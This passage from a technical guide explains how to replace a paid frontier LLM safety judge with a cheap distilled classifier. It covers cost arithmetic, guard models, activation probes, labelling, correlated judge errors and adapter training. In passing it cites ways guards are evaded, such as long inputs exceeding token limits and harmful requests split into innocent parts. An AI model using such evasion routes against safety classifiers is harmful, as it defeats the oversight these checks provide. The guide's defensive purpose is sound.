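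| Upkeep | 8 hours a month at $100 | $26 a day |
| GPU | One H100 at $2.74 an hour | $66 a day |

The ten-minute estimate uses the same kind of arithmetic as before. Training with LoRA takes about four operations per weight per token, and three passes over 5,000 messages come to 19 million tokens. The total is 2.4 × 10^17 operations, which take 600 seconds at 40% of peak throughput.

Computing is a small part of the up-front cost. Even 100,000 labels would cost only $5,850. The engineer's two weeks make up more than four fifths of the total in the table, and a team's first check will probably take longer than that. Spread over a year, the one-off costs add $26 a day, bringing the distilled judge's total cost to about $118 a day.

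| Prompted judge | Price per 1,000 checks | Break-even, rent only at $2.74 an hour | Rent only at $4.50 | All first-year costs at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $19.50 | 3,400 a day | 5,500 | 6,100 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $3.90 | 16,900 | 27,700 | 30,400 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.195 | 337,000 | 554,000 | 607,000 |

The break-even on rent is almost the same against Sol as in the older calculation, because Sol costs about as much as GPT-4.1 did. It is twenty times higher against Luna. The price p should therefore be that of the cheapest prompted model that does well enough on the gold set. An operator who compares a distilled judge with Astra, when Luna would have passed the same test, will overstate the saving a hundredfold.

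The comparison also assumes that the operator would otherwise have judged every reply. If the operator has 100,000 replies a day and sends Sol a 5% sample, judging costs $19.50 a day, so switching to a distilled judge at $118 a day raises the bill sixfold. In return, the operator gets full coverage and verdicts early enough to block a reply, which may well be worth the extra $100 or so a day.

Buying a GPU instead of renting one cuts the hardware cost to a few dollars a day. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, tested consumer graphics cards with models of 8 to 27 billion weights. They estimate that the card and its electricity, excluding labour, cost about $0.02–0.09 per million tokens with the hardware written off over two years. That is $0.025–0.11 per thousand checks of this size. Their top card, the RTX 5090, costs about $2,000, or $2.74 a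 day over two years, plus a dollar or two a day for power. But engineering and upkeep still cost $53 a day, so the break-even against Sol falls only to about 15,000 checks a day. For a single check at modest volume, labour matters more than hardware. A second check on the same GPU adds labour but no GPU cost, so distillation makes more financial sense for an operator with many checks.

### Falling prices

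The break-even point changes as AI gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell 13-fold a year on average. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. The price of fixed performance is the relevant one here because a safety check doesn't get harder every year. However, Roodman and Bye's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, and none involves judging messages.

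The rate also depends on how new the ability is. Roodman and Bye found that the cost falls 75-fold a year when models first reach a score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Models could answer many yes-or-no safety questions passably several years ago, so the slower rate probably fits those questions better. At that rate, with rent unchanged, the break-even against a judge as good as Sol would rise from 16,900 checks a day to 79,000 after one year. At the 13-fold rate, it would rise to 219,000.

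GPU rent has risen, which makes it harder for distillation to save money. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The October index in EconoTimes was up another 4.6% from the month before. Meanwhile, the cheapest models have become cheaper. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* set the price of GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens from July 30, 2026. GPT-6 Luna costs half as much for input and less than half as much for output, which lowers the cost of the example check from $0.42 to $0.20 per thousand.

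Falling prices can eliminate most of a projected saving. At 100,000 checks a day, with Sol as the alternative and the costs from the table above, the distilled judge would save about $99,000 in its first year if Sol's price never changed. If the price of an equally good judge falls steadily at the 13-fold rate, the prompted judge becomes cheaper to run after about seven months, when the project has saved only about $14,000. At the 4.7-fold rate, the distilled judge stays cheaper to run for eleven months and saves $29,000. With Luna as the alternative, it would not recover its up-front cost at either rate, even at a million checks a day. With Sol as the alternative and a million checks a day, it still saves around $470,000 in the first year at the 13-fold rate, so falling prices are much less of a concern for large operators.

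Knoop and Holtmann's break-even estimate is already out of date. They calculated in January 2026 that hardware would pay for itself in under four months at 30 million tokens a day, which is 24,000 of these checks. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, that traffic costs $4.68 a day, so a $2,000 card would take about 14 months to pay for itself, not counting electricity and the rest of the computer.

These projections somewhat understate the savings from distillation. They assume that the operator switches to each cheaper model as soon as it comes out, and each switch requires retesting the prompt on the gold set. Small open models improve too, so next year's distilled judge might run on a smaller backbone. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, points out that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, so part of the price fall is a subsidy that can end. An operator should still want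 a distilled judge to repay its cost within months, and treat any saving in the second year as a bonus.

### Prompting a small model

The same small open model can answer a check from a written prompt alone. The GPU costs the same, and the operator skips the labels, the training and much of the engineering, so the choice between prompting and distilling depends only on accuracy.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges without fine-tuning them. Each judge saw a question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. The questions came from eight datasets in mathematics, science and general reasoning. In one setting the judge had to answer within 10 tokens, and in the other it could reason for up to 8,192. Each setting involved 64,824 judgments.

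| Model | Weights | Accuracy, 10 tokens | Accuracy, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1B | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3B | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3B | 77.7% | 76.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 88.2% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 89.6% | 87.2% |

Llama-3.2-3B, the default backbone in Luna-2, gets about 20% of short verdicts wrong. Phi-4-mini is only slightly larger and gets about 12% wrong, so switching to it removes two fifths of the errors without labelling any data. A model almost four times the size still makes most of the remaining errors.

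None of these are safety tasks. A judge given a reference answer often only has to compare two numbers, but a safety check has no reference answer, only a definition. The effect of reasoning also varies by task more than the averages show. Qwen3-4B's overall score barely changes, but on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, it scores 71% with a short answer and 95% with reasoning. A check that depends on what a customer meant is probably closer to WinoGrande than to arithmetic. But reasoning brings back the delay and cost that a one-token judge avoids. Fine-tuning might recover some of that gain without the extra tokens, but Laddha and colleagues didn't test that.

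Trying a prompted small model first takes an afternoon once a gold set exists. If it catches nearly as many violations as the frontier judge without wrongly flagging more safe messages, distillation only adds cost. Prompting is also better when the definition changes every few weeks, since the operator can edit a sentence instead of relabelling and retraining. Below several hundred thousand checks a day, using a cheap model through an API also avoids paying for a GPU. For logs that can wait, OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a further discount of 30% for results within two hours and 40% within eight, which brings Luna down to about $0.12 per thousand checks.

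### Using a ready-made guard model

A guard model needs no training data from the operator and checks its whole list of categories in one pass. Many guards have about 8 billion weights. By the arithmetic above, a guard of that size takes 2 × 10^13 operations for 1,250 tokens, so an H100 can run at most about 50 passes a second instead of 125. The guard is still cheaper than distillation if its one pass replaces three or more separate checks. At low traffic, the extra operations only use GPU time that would otherwise be idle.

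Hosted guards suit smaller operators. Azure Content Safety, at the $1.65 per thousand checks that Goel and colleagues give, costs less than a distilled judge up to about 72,000 checks a day, counting all first-year costs. But it now costs over eight times as much as prompting GPT-6 Luna, so its main advantage is speed. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), who work for the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI, found that judges built on large language models are typically 5 to 10 times slower than classifiers. They also wrote long attacks to exploit the input limits that many guards have, such as 4,096 tokens. An operator with long conversations should test for this weakness before buying a guard.

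The main risk is that the guard was built to enforce a slightly different policy from the operator's. Llama Guard's F1 on the AEGIS policy was 0.62 before Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned it and 0.85 afterwards, and no saving in GPU time makes up for a gap that large. A guard is a better choice than distillation when the two policies are close, which is plausible for threats or sexual content but much less likely for a rule such as "don't promise a refund".

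### Reading the chatbot's own activations

All the options so far run the conversation through a second model. But the chatbot's layers have already represented the text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a small classifier can use those instead. The simplest such classifier is a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability.

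At Apple, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared several such classifiers in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*. The most elaborate is a "ladder" network, a shrunken copy of the chatbot that runs beside it and takes in activations at every layer. Unlike LoRA adapters, these adapters leave the chatbot's own computation unchanged, and each adds less than 1% to the chatbot's operations. The researchers compared them mainly with a separate guard, a full copy of the chatbot's model that they fine-tuned with LoRA. Such a guard can't reuse the chatbot's KV cache, so it has to process the whole conversation again, which adds 100% to the operations.

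The table gives AUROC for two of the four models tested. The datasets cover subtle hate speech (ToxiGen), unsafe requests (AEGIS 2.0), unsafe replies (BeaverTails) and summaries with false details (SummEdits).

| Chatbot model and classifier | ToxiGen | AEGIS 2.0 | BeaverTails | SummEdits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, linear probe | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ladder network | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
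| Qwen2.5-7B, separate LoRA guard | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, separate 25M guard | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B, linear probe | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B, ladder network | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B, separate LoRA guard | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, separate 27M guard | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

On both Qwen models, the ladder network equals or beats the LoRA guard on every dataset. On Mistral and Google's Gemma, the LoRA guard scores higher on every dataset, by 0.01 on the first three and by 0.02–0.04 on SummEdits. Even the linear probe comes close to the guard on hate speech and unsafe requests, but on SummEdits with Mistral it scores 0.62 against the guard's 0.92. An operator who tested the probe only on hate speech would miss this failure.

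Krishna and colleagues also tried using the chatbot's own model as the judge, by adding a judge prompt after the conversation. The KV cache still holds the conversation, so only the added prompt needs processing. Results ranged from 0.98 for hate speech on Gemma to 0.57 for unsafe replies on Qwen2.5-7B, so the method needs testing on each model.

The 100% overhead applies to a guard as large as the chatbot. A 3B distilled judge adds a little under half to the compute a 7B chatbot uses to read a conversation, and about 5% for a 70B chatbot. The activation classifier's compute advantage is therefore largest for small chatbots and nearly disappears for very large ones, though it still avoids running a second server.

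An activation classifier saves nothing on labels or the gold set. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that the more complex versions take extra engineering, and they never ran more than two of their modules together. Each classifier is also tied to one chatbot model, so replacing that model means retraining every classifier, while a distilled judge that reads plain text keeps working. The operator also needs access to the activations, which rules out a chatbot rented through an ordinary API. For a company that runs its own open-weight chatbot and rarely changes it, an activation classifier should usually cost less than a distilled judge, and a linear probe is simple enough to try first.

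## Writing the check and collecting labels

Training a small judge takes minutes on a GPU. Most of the work comes earlier, in defining the check precisely and collecting labels that fit the definition. The judge learns any mistakes in those labels, and a test set with the same mistakes won't reveal them.

### From a policy to a question

If a company's policy forbids its chatbot from promising refunds, the judge needs a narrower question, such as "Does the chatbot's latest reply tell the customer that they will get a refund?" A "yes" should mean a violation, so that precision and recall measure how well the judge detects violations. The written check also specifies the answer for cases where reasonable people would hesitate.

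| Reply | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You may be eligible for a refund." | No | It only raises a possibility |
| "Approved refunds arrive within ten days." | No | It describes the process |
| "Done, you'll have the money by Friday." | Yes, if the customer had asked for a refund | The earlier message turns it into a promise |
| "I'll send you a voucher for the full amount." | No | This policy covers only money |

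The third reply can't be judged on its own, so the check also has to state how much of the conversation the judge reads. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained two small classifiers that were given only the last question and answer, in *Do Encoders Suffice?*. The smaller one missed half of the successful attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. The larger one missed 12%, but flagged nearly three times as many replies overall.

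Vague categories hurt large and small models alike. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, distilled Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B into much smaller models using seven categories of harm. The teacher and its stronger students had F1 scores between 0.63 and 0.78 on physical harm and sexual content, but between 0.29 and 0.42 on harmful advice and illicit acts. The researchers suspect the category definitions caused the low scores. This is plausible because the two weak categories differ mainly in whether the harmful text is phrased as advice. The gold labels could also be a cause, since the researchers converted them from other benchmarks' categories and didn't check the conversion against human judgment.

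### The gold set

Two people should label each gold message separately, without seeing a model's answer. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of messages on which the two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each flagged messages at random at their own usual rate. Suppose each person flags 50 of 500 messages and they agree on 470. Then p_o is 0.94 and p_e is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.67. Despite 94% agreement overall, both people flagged only 35 of the 65 messages that at least one of them flagged. Disagreements like these usually mean the check doesn't cover an edge case, so the operator adds a rule for it and both people relabel the affected messages.

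The number of violations in the gold set matters more than its total size. If a judge catches 45 of 50 violations, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 96%. With 180 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to 85–93%. If 1% of traffic breaks the rule, 500 random messages will contain about five violations, so someone has to search for more, perhaps with keywords or customer complaints. Those finds are best kept apart from the random sample, because only that sample shows how many false alarms to expect in live traffic.

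The set also needs harmless messages that look like violations. Cruz Filho and colleagues found that every public benchmark in their gold set contained only unsafe prompts, so they could not measure false alarms. They added 600 harmless prompts, most chosen to resemble unsafe ones. A simple classifier based on word counts flagged 25% of the harmless prompts, while the teacher flagged 5%.

### Testing the teacher

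The frontier judge should label training data only after it has done well on the gold set. Cruz Filho and colleagues picked their teacher by testing several guard models this way. The gold labels didn't come from the teacher, since scores against its own labels would measure only agreement with the teacher.

The researchers also found two kinds of error in the teacher's training labels. The teacher often missed personal data in a synthetic collection where all 1,711 rows contained some, and it marked some prompts from two collections of attacks as safe. The researchers overrode these labels during training but kept the originals on disk so that they could measure the effect of the overrides. The effect was too small to distinguish from noise, perhaps because the overrides affected under 3% of the rows. They tested the overrides only on their cheapest neural network, with one training run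 for each version of the labels.

Examples in the judge's prompt can also introduce bias. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested judges of answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples in the prompt were acceptable answers, the judge accepted 20–30 percentage points more answers than people did. An equal tilt towards rejection had no such effect. This judge agreed poorly with people overall, so a stronger one may be less sensitive to the examples. Still, a teacher prompted mostly with safe examples may miss violations. Operators can easily check for this by comparing its flag rate with the human rate on the gold set.

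A good teacher and a faithful student don't guarantee an accurate student. Suppose the teacher is right on 95% of messages and the student agrees with it on 95%. If every disagreement falls on a message the teacher got wrong, the student is right 100% of the time. If every disagreement falls on a message the teacher got right, the student's accuracy is 90%. When the disagreements are independent of the teacher's errors, it is

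0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

The second term covers messages that the student gets right by disagreeing with a mistaken teacher. Only the gold set can show where a student falls in this range. In Cruz Filho and colleagues' tests, the teacher caught 73.6% of harmful prompts, while a student with half a billion weights caught 70.8% and raised slightly fewer false alarms. Distillation lost little in these tests, but both models missed more than a quarter of the harmful prompts.

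### Choosing the messages

Most of the training messages should come from real traffic, because it contains the spelling, languages and topics that the judge will have to handle. The operator needs to search for rare violations here too. One way is to run a filter that takes little compute over the logs and label the messages it flags, but the filter will tend to find obvious cases.

A language model can write examples of harms that rarely appear in the logs. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for a guard model covering finance, medicine and law. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful requests about each one. They also produced harmless requests on the same subjects, so that the guard model wouldn't learn to treat jargon as a sign of harm. Three other models then labelled every example, and the researchers discarded any example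 whose label contradicted its intended type.

Training without this specialist data lowered F1 for requests on the specialist test from 93.3 to 85.3. But the test examples came from the same kind of generator as that data, so part of the difference may come from familiarity with the generator's style. Leaving out human-written data barely changed the specialist score but lowered average F1 for replies on public benchmarks from 78.5 to 73.9. Both results support mixing data sources, which Luna-2 does too.

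Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, used a stricter filter. A model wrote each message to fit a chosen answer, and a second pass picked an answer without being shown the chosen one. They kept only the messages where the two answers matched. Even so, a model from another family gave a different label to 3.5% of the test messages.

### Keeping test messages out of training

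A random split of the rows usually puts near-copies on both sides. If the operator labels a ten-turn conversation after each turn, the ten examples overlap, and a student can recognise the conversation instead of the violation. Jeon and colleagues had about 57 rows per question (563,216 rows from 9,968 questions), because sixteen chatbots had answered the same questions under several kinds of attack. They put all the rows for a question on the same side of the split.

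An operator should do the same with conversations, and with all variants a generator wrote from one seed. Holding out a whole source, such as one customer or one generator, gives a harder and more informative test. Near-duplicates can still appear in more than one source. Cruz Filho and colleagues compared normalised copies of every prompt and deleted any training prompt that matched a test prompt. Choi and colleagues converted texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and removed pairs with a similarity above 0.9, which also catches paraphrases.

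### What to record from the frontier judge

The operator needs to record at least the judge's verdict on each message. An operator can also ask the judge the same question several times and record the share of "yes" votes. If four of five votes are "yes", the student trains towards a probability of 0.8 instead of 1. This target is called a soft label, and it should help the student learn which messages are borderline.

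Repeated votes can be nearly identical. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled the same judge repeatedly on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. The correlation between a judge's errors was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. If a judge is right 80% of the time, two votes on the same message would differ 1.6% of the time at a correlation of 0.95 and 9.6% of the time at 0.70. The vote share therefore measures how consistent the judge is, and a judge can be consistently wrong. Three votes on every message would triple the labelling bill but produce soft labels for only a small fraction of the data. Trying repeated votes on a few hundred messages first would cost less. An open-weight teacher makes repeated votes unnecessary, because the operator can read the probability from its logits in one pass.

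Having the judge give a one-sentence reason with each verdict is worth the extra tokens, even if the student is never trained on the reasons. Someone auditing 100 verdicts can use the reasons to find which clause of the check the judge misread, which is hard to work out from a bare "yes". Some operators also train the student on the reasons.

Each row also needs a record of its origin. *IndicGuard*'s dataset records whether a person or a jury of models supplied each label. If each row also lists the prompt version, the teacher's name and the message source, an operator who finds a faulty prompt, teacher or source can relabel only the affected rows.

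### Votes from several models

Using different models as teachers looks like a better way to remove errors. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8% if the models make errors independently. Independence is doubtful, because language models learn from similar data and tend to make mistakes on the same messages.

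Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested it with nine models from seven families. They answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling turns this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

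n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The panel was right on 72.0% of questions, and the best single model on 71.8%. In a simulation with independent errors, the panel reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

The same correlation would undo most of the gain in the three-judge example. Yang and colleagues use a statistical model for correlated votes. In that model, when three judges are each right 90% of the time and their votes have a correlation of 0.391, the majority is right about 92% of the time. With a correlation of 0.95, the value for repeated votes from one Qwen3 model, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as a single judge.

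People disagree on many of Kohli's questions, so some of the models' "errors" are minority opinions. However, a test on preferences between chatbot answers gave a similar 2.0 effective votes. Extra judges also added little on safety judgments. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) found that seven judges together were right on 84.1% of cases from JailbreakBench, a collection of attacks on chatbots, compared with 83.5% for the best single judge. Adding a judge only when it improved results on a small labelled set gave 85.3% with an average of 2.3 calls per case.

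Choosing teachers from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are individually accurate, and operators would pick accurate models as teachers. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Using a different type of model may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the most confident errors of Jev, a commercial classifier that returns only probabilities. Language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors had been independent. Most of those tasks involved rating quality on a scale, so a shared tendency toward low ratings could explain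 part of the overlap.

*ExpGuard* is the best evidence for voting. Choi and colleagues used models from three companies and kept an example only if at least two models agreed on the category of harm. Finance experts then audited the test labels, and kappa was excellent, at 0.89 for requests and 0.98 for replies. But the experts had co-written the paper and were correcting existing labels, which usually produces higher agreement than labelling from scratch. A generator had also written many of the examples to be clearly harmful or clearly harmless.

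Judges also disagree when they work from different definitions. Jeon and colleagues combined seven safety judges, each with its own prompt or list of harms, and the judges' overall kappa was only 0.23. The researchers then kept only rows that all seven judges labeled safe or at least five labeled harmful, which discarded 45% of the data and raised kappa to 0.81. The rise was almost guaranteed because the filter selected for agreement. It also removed the borderline cases that a student most needs to learn. An operator with one written check should give every judge the same text.

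Disagreement is still useful for deciding what people should review. Kohli's panel was right on 91% of the questions where it was unanimous and on only 63% of the rest. Sending the split votes to a person focuses review on the labels most likely to be wrong. People also need to review a small random sample of unanimous verdicts, since errors that all the judges share appear only there.

### How label errors reach the student

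Khan and Misri measured the damage from wrong labels by deliberately corrupting their training data. Their student was an encoder with 395 million weights that chose answers to questions such as which department should handle a support ticket. With clean labels, it was right 86.9% of the time.

| Corrupted training labels | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | −0.2 |
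| 20%, at random | −3.4 |
| 40%, at random | −8.7 |
| 20%, each answer always swapped for the one it most resembles | −7.4 |

Random label errors partly cancel out, but the student learns systematic errors as if they were correct. A teacher that misinterprets a definition makes systematic errors, so an hour spent on the check's wording can improve the student more than thousands of extra labels. The noisy labels also made the student's confidence scores lower than its accuracy justified, so a threshold that suited an earlier version of the judge may not suit the next one.

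When violations are rare, even a small random error rate is serious. If 250 of 5,000 messages are violations and the teacher is right 95% of the time on both violations and safe messages, it correctly flags about 238 violations and wrongly flags about 238 safe messages, so half of its "yes" labels are wrong. Reviewing all 475 flagged messages at two minutes each takes one person about 16 hours, costs about $630 at $40 an hour, and removes nearly all of those errors. The dozen violations that the teacher missed stay labeled "no" in the data.

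A special training loss can reduce the influence of bad labels. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) found that this works best when the loss matches the teacher's pattern of errors. Measuring that pattern takes a small set of clean labels, so the method still needs some human work.

### How many labels to collect

Khan and Misri also trained the same encoder on subsets of their data and compared it with a classifier that counts words and letter sequences.

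| Labelled examples | Encoder | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4% | – |
| 143 | 74.3% | 52.6% |
| 564 | 79.8% | 71.3% |
| 1,413 | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| 2,818 | 86.9% | 85.9% |

Most of the gain comes from the first 1,400 examples, and at 2,800 the encoder does only slightly better than counting words. The encoder came within five points of its final accuracy with 2 to 66 examples per possible answer, depending on the task. A yes-or-no check has only two answers, so a few hundred examples of each might seem like plenty.

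That is probably too optimistic for real traffic, because the same generator wrote the training and test messages, and generated messages vary less than customers' messages. A few thousand labels, including several hundred varied violations, is a more cautious starting point. The operator can then train on a quarter, half and all of the data. If going from half to all of the data improves the gold-set score by less than the difference between two runs with different random seeds, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to help. Seeds can matter a lot on small sets; two runs on 564 examples differed by 2.3 points.

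### Judges distilled from a single teacher

Some developers publish enough detail about a distilled judge to show what it lost in distillation. Zaynoid's *JSL-9B-judge* describes a rank-32 adapter on Qwen3.5-9B that copies a 27B judge of medical chatbots. The judge marks each answer PASS or FAIL on a list of criteria, such as whether the instructions are specific. Zaynoid trained the adapter on 15,633 examples and tested it on 12,290 individual verdicts.

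| Measure against the 27B teacher | Untrained 9B | Distilled 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 88.1% | 93.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Share of the teacher's FAILs found | 67% | 77% |
| Share of its own FAILs that the teacher shares | 59% | 77% |

The distilled judge agrees with its teacher 93.0% of the time, but a judge that always answered PASS would agree 85.0% of the time. The distilled judge misses almost a quarter of the failures that the teacher finds. Part of the disagreement comes from the labels. The teacher sampled its answers at random instead of always giving the most likely one, and Zaynoid blames this for noise on one criterion where PASS and FAIL were almost equally common. The model page reports no comparison with doctors. If the teacher were right 95% of the time, a distilled judge that agreed with it 93% of the time could be right anywhere from 88% to 98% of the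 time.

Tynapse's *drift-sentry-4b-v1* is a smaller judge for AI agents, also a rank-32 adapter, with Qwen3.6-27B as its only teacher. It assigns each response to one of six kinds of failure or to "normal", and it matches the labels on 87.3% of 50,000 test examples. Tynapse used different families of scenarios for training and testing, but a model wrote the labels and people had not fully checked them. Like the medical judge's 93.0%, the score mostly measures how well the student copies its teacher. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence that students keep recognisable traces of their teachers, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. Cruz Filho and colleagues' recall figures are more useful to an operator, because they compare both teacher and student with labels from a separate source.

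### Whether the teacher's terms allow it

AI companies restrict what customers may train on their models' output. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* forbids using output to develop AI models that compete with its products, except under a "Permitted Exception". OpenAI's *Business Terms* include an exception for models that mainly categorise, classify or organise data. In the 2023 version, it applies only if the customer doesn't distribute the classifier or offer it commercially to third parties. A company that distils GPT-6 into a judge for its own chatbot would qualify under that wording, but a vendor that sells the judge would not. The operator should check which document governs its account and how that document defines the exception.

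Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* prohibit using its services to build competing products or train competing AI models. Google's terms for the Gemini API also prohibit developing models that compete with the service. An in-house check for refund promises hardly competes with Claude or Gemini as a product, although it does replace paid calls to them. Getting written confirmation from the provider takes little effort compared with relabelling everything later.

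Licensing is simpler for open-weight teachers. Qwen3.5-9B, the backbone of the medical judge, has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and doesn't restrict training on the model's output. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also allows training on the model's output, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must put "Llama" at the start of its name.

The messages can also come with terms that restrict their use. Cruz Filho and colleagues separated 75,112 public prompts whose terms allow commercial use from 22,332 whose terms don't, and trained the same small network with and without the second group. Adding the restricted data changed average F1 by only 0.005 and raised false alarms on harmless prompts from 16.7% to 19.3%. But it improved detection of self-harm, the rarest category, so an operator who leaves such data out may need to find or write more examples of the rarest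 harms.

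## Training the adapter

Before training, an engineer has to choose a backbone, the matrices to adapt, a rank, a scaling factor, a learning rate and the form of the model's answer. Most published advice on these choices comes from experiments on mathematics, code and chat, and may not apply to one-word safety verdicts. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these choices on a safety check. All six researchers work at Fiddler, the monitoring vendor, though the study doesn't involve a Fiddler product.

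### A controlled comparison

The check asks whether a user's prompt is safe or unsafe. Alderete and colleagues trained on Aegis 2.0, a public dataset in which people, rather than a frontier judge, labelled every prompt. They used two models from the Ettin family, each with about 400 million weights. One is an encoder, which processes each token using the text before and after it, and the other is a decoder, the usual kind of language model, which uses only the text before it. Both models learned from the same text and have the same number and width of layers, so a difference in accuracy should come from the design.

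The team trained each version for one pass over the same 29,095 prompts. They repeated each run with 15 random seeds, or nine for the versions that write a reason. The test set had 1,709 prompts after the team removed 219 that also appeared in the training data, 34 of them with contradictory labels. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of safe prompts that the model lets through, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

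| Model and form of answer | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, new output layer | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| Decoder, new output layer | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| Decoder, verdict word | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Decoder, verdict word and reason | 82.7% | 82.6% |

The team set the learning rates for these runs in advance, using values from earlier papers, and this choice turned out to matter a lot.

### Choosing the backbone

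The encoder beats the decoder by about 4 points when both use a new output layer, probably because every position in an encoder can use the whole message, while only the last position in a decoder can.

Jeon and colleagues also got good results from encoders. On attacks from outside the training data, their Ettin encoder, with 150 million weights, had an F1 of 0.55, against 0.39 for Llama Guard 4, a guard model with 12 billion weights. The best prompted judge reached 0.77. This is weak evidence about design, because the models also differ in size and training data. The test labels are puzzling because they supposedly describe the prompts, most of which are harmful, yet the scores imply that only about 5% of the examples counted as harmful.

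On the same machine, Jeon and colleagues' encoder, which has 400 million weights, handled 101 conversations a second, while Llama Guard 4 handled 1.3. Most of that difference comes from the encoder's smaller size. A small student can still be accurate. *HarmAug* (2024) reports a distilled classifier with 435 million weights whose F1 is comparable to that of guard models with over 7 billion.

An encoder is therefore a good choice for a single check that runs often. For an operator with many checks, a decoder has the advantage of answering a new one from a written prompt before anyone has trained an adapter. It can also learn from written reasons, which lets the LoRA decoder match the LoRA encoder in the table. But the encoder later gained almost 2 points from a better learning rate, so it may still be slightly ahead at this size.

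The engineer also has to choose between a general model and a guard model as the backbone. *IndicGuard* used a general model, Gemma-3. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) also started from a general model, Gemma-3n E4B, and trained separate adapters for toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection. Neither project compared its backbone with a guard model on the same training data.

A guard model has already learned to separate threats from harmless text, so it might need fewer examples for a similar check. But the adapter has to override the guard's policy wherever the operator's differs, and safety training probably helps very little with a check on refund promises. All the adapters share one backbone, so a guard that suits two checks out of ten would also be used for the other eight. A general model is therefore the safer default. It's still worth training the same check on both,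 since that takes two runs of about ten minutes, or roughly a dollar of GPU time.

### Layers and rank

Li and colleagues note that the original LoRA work adapted only the query and value matrices. Luna-2's default covers all four attention matrices but leaves out the feed-forward block. Experiments in *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, suggest that leaving it out is a mistake. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices learned better than a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices, although the two had about the same number of weights. Adapting both sets of matrices gave no further gain.

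Those experiments measured how well the model predicted text in instruction and reasoning datasets. A yes-or-no check is simpler, so adapting only the attention matrices may be enough. But adapting all seven matrices is a sensible precaution unless GPU memory is already short, because on Llama-3.2-3B it only increases the adapter from 18 MB to 49 MB.

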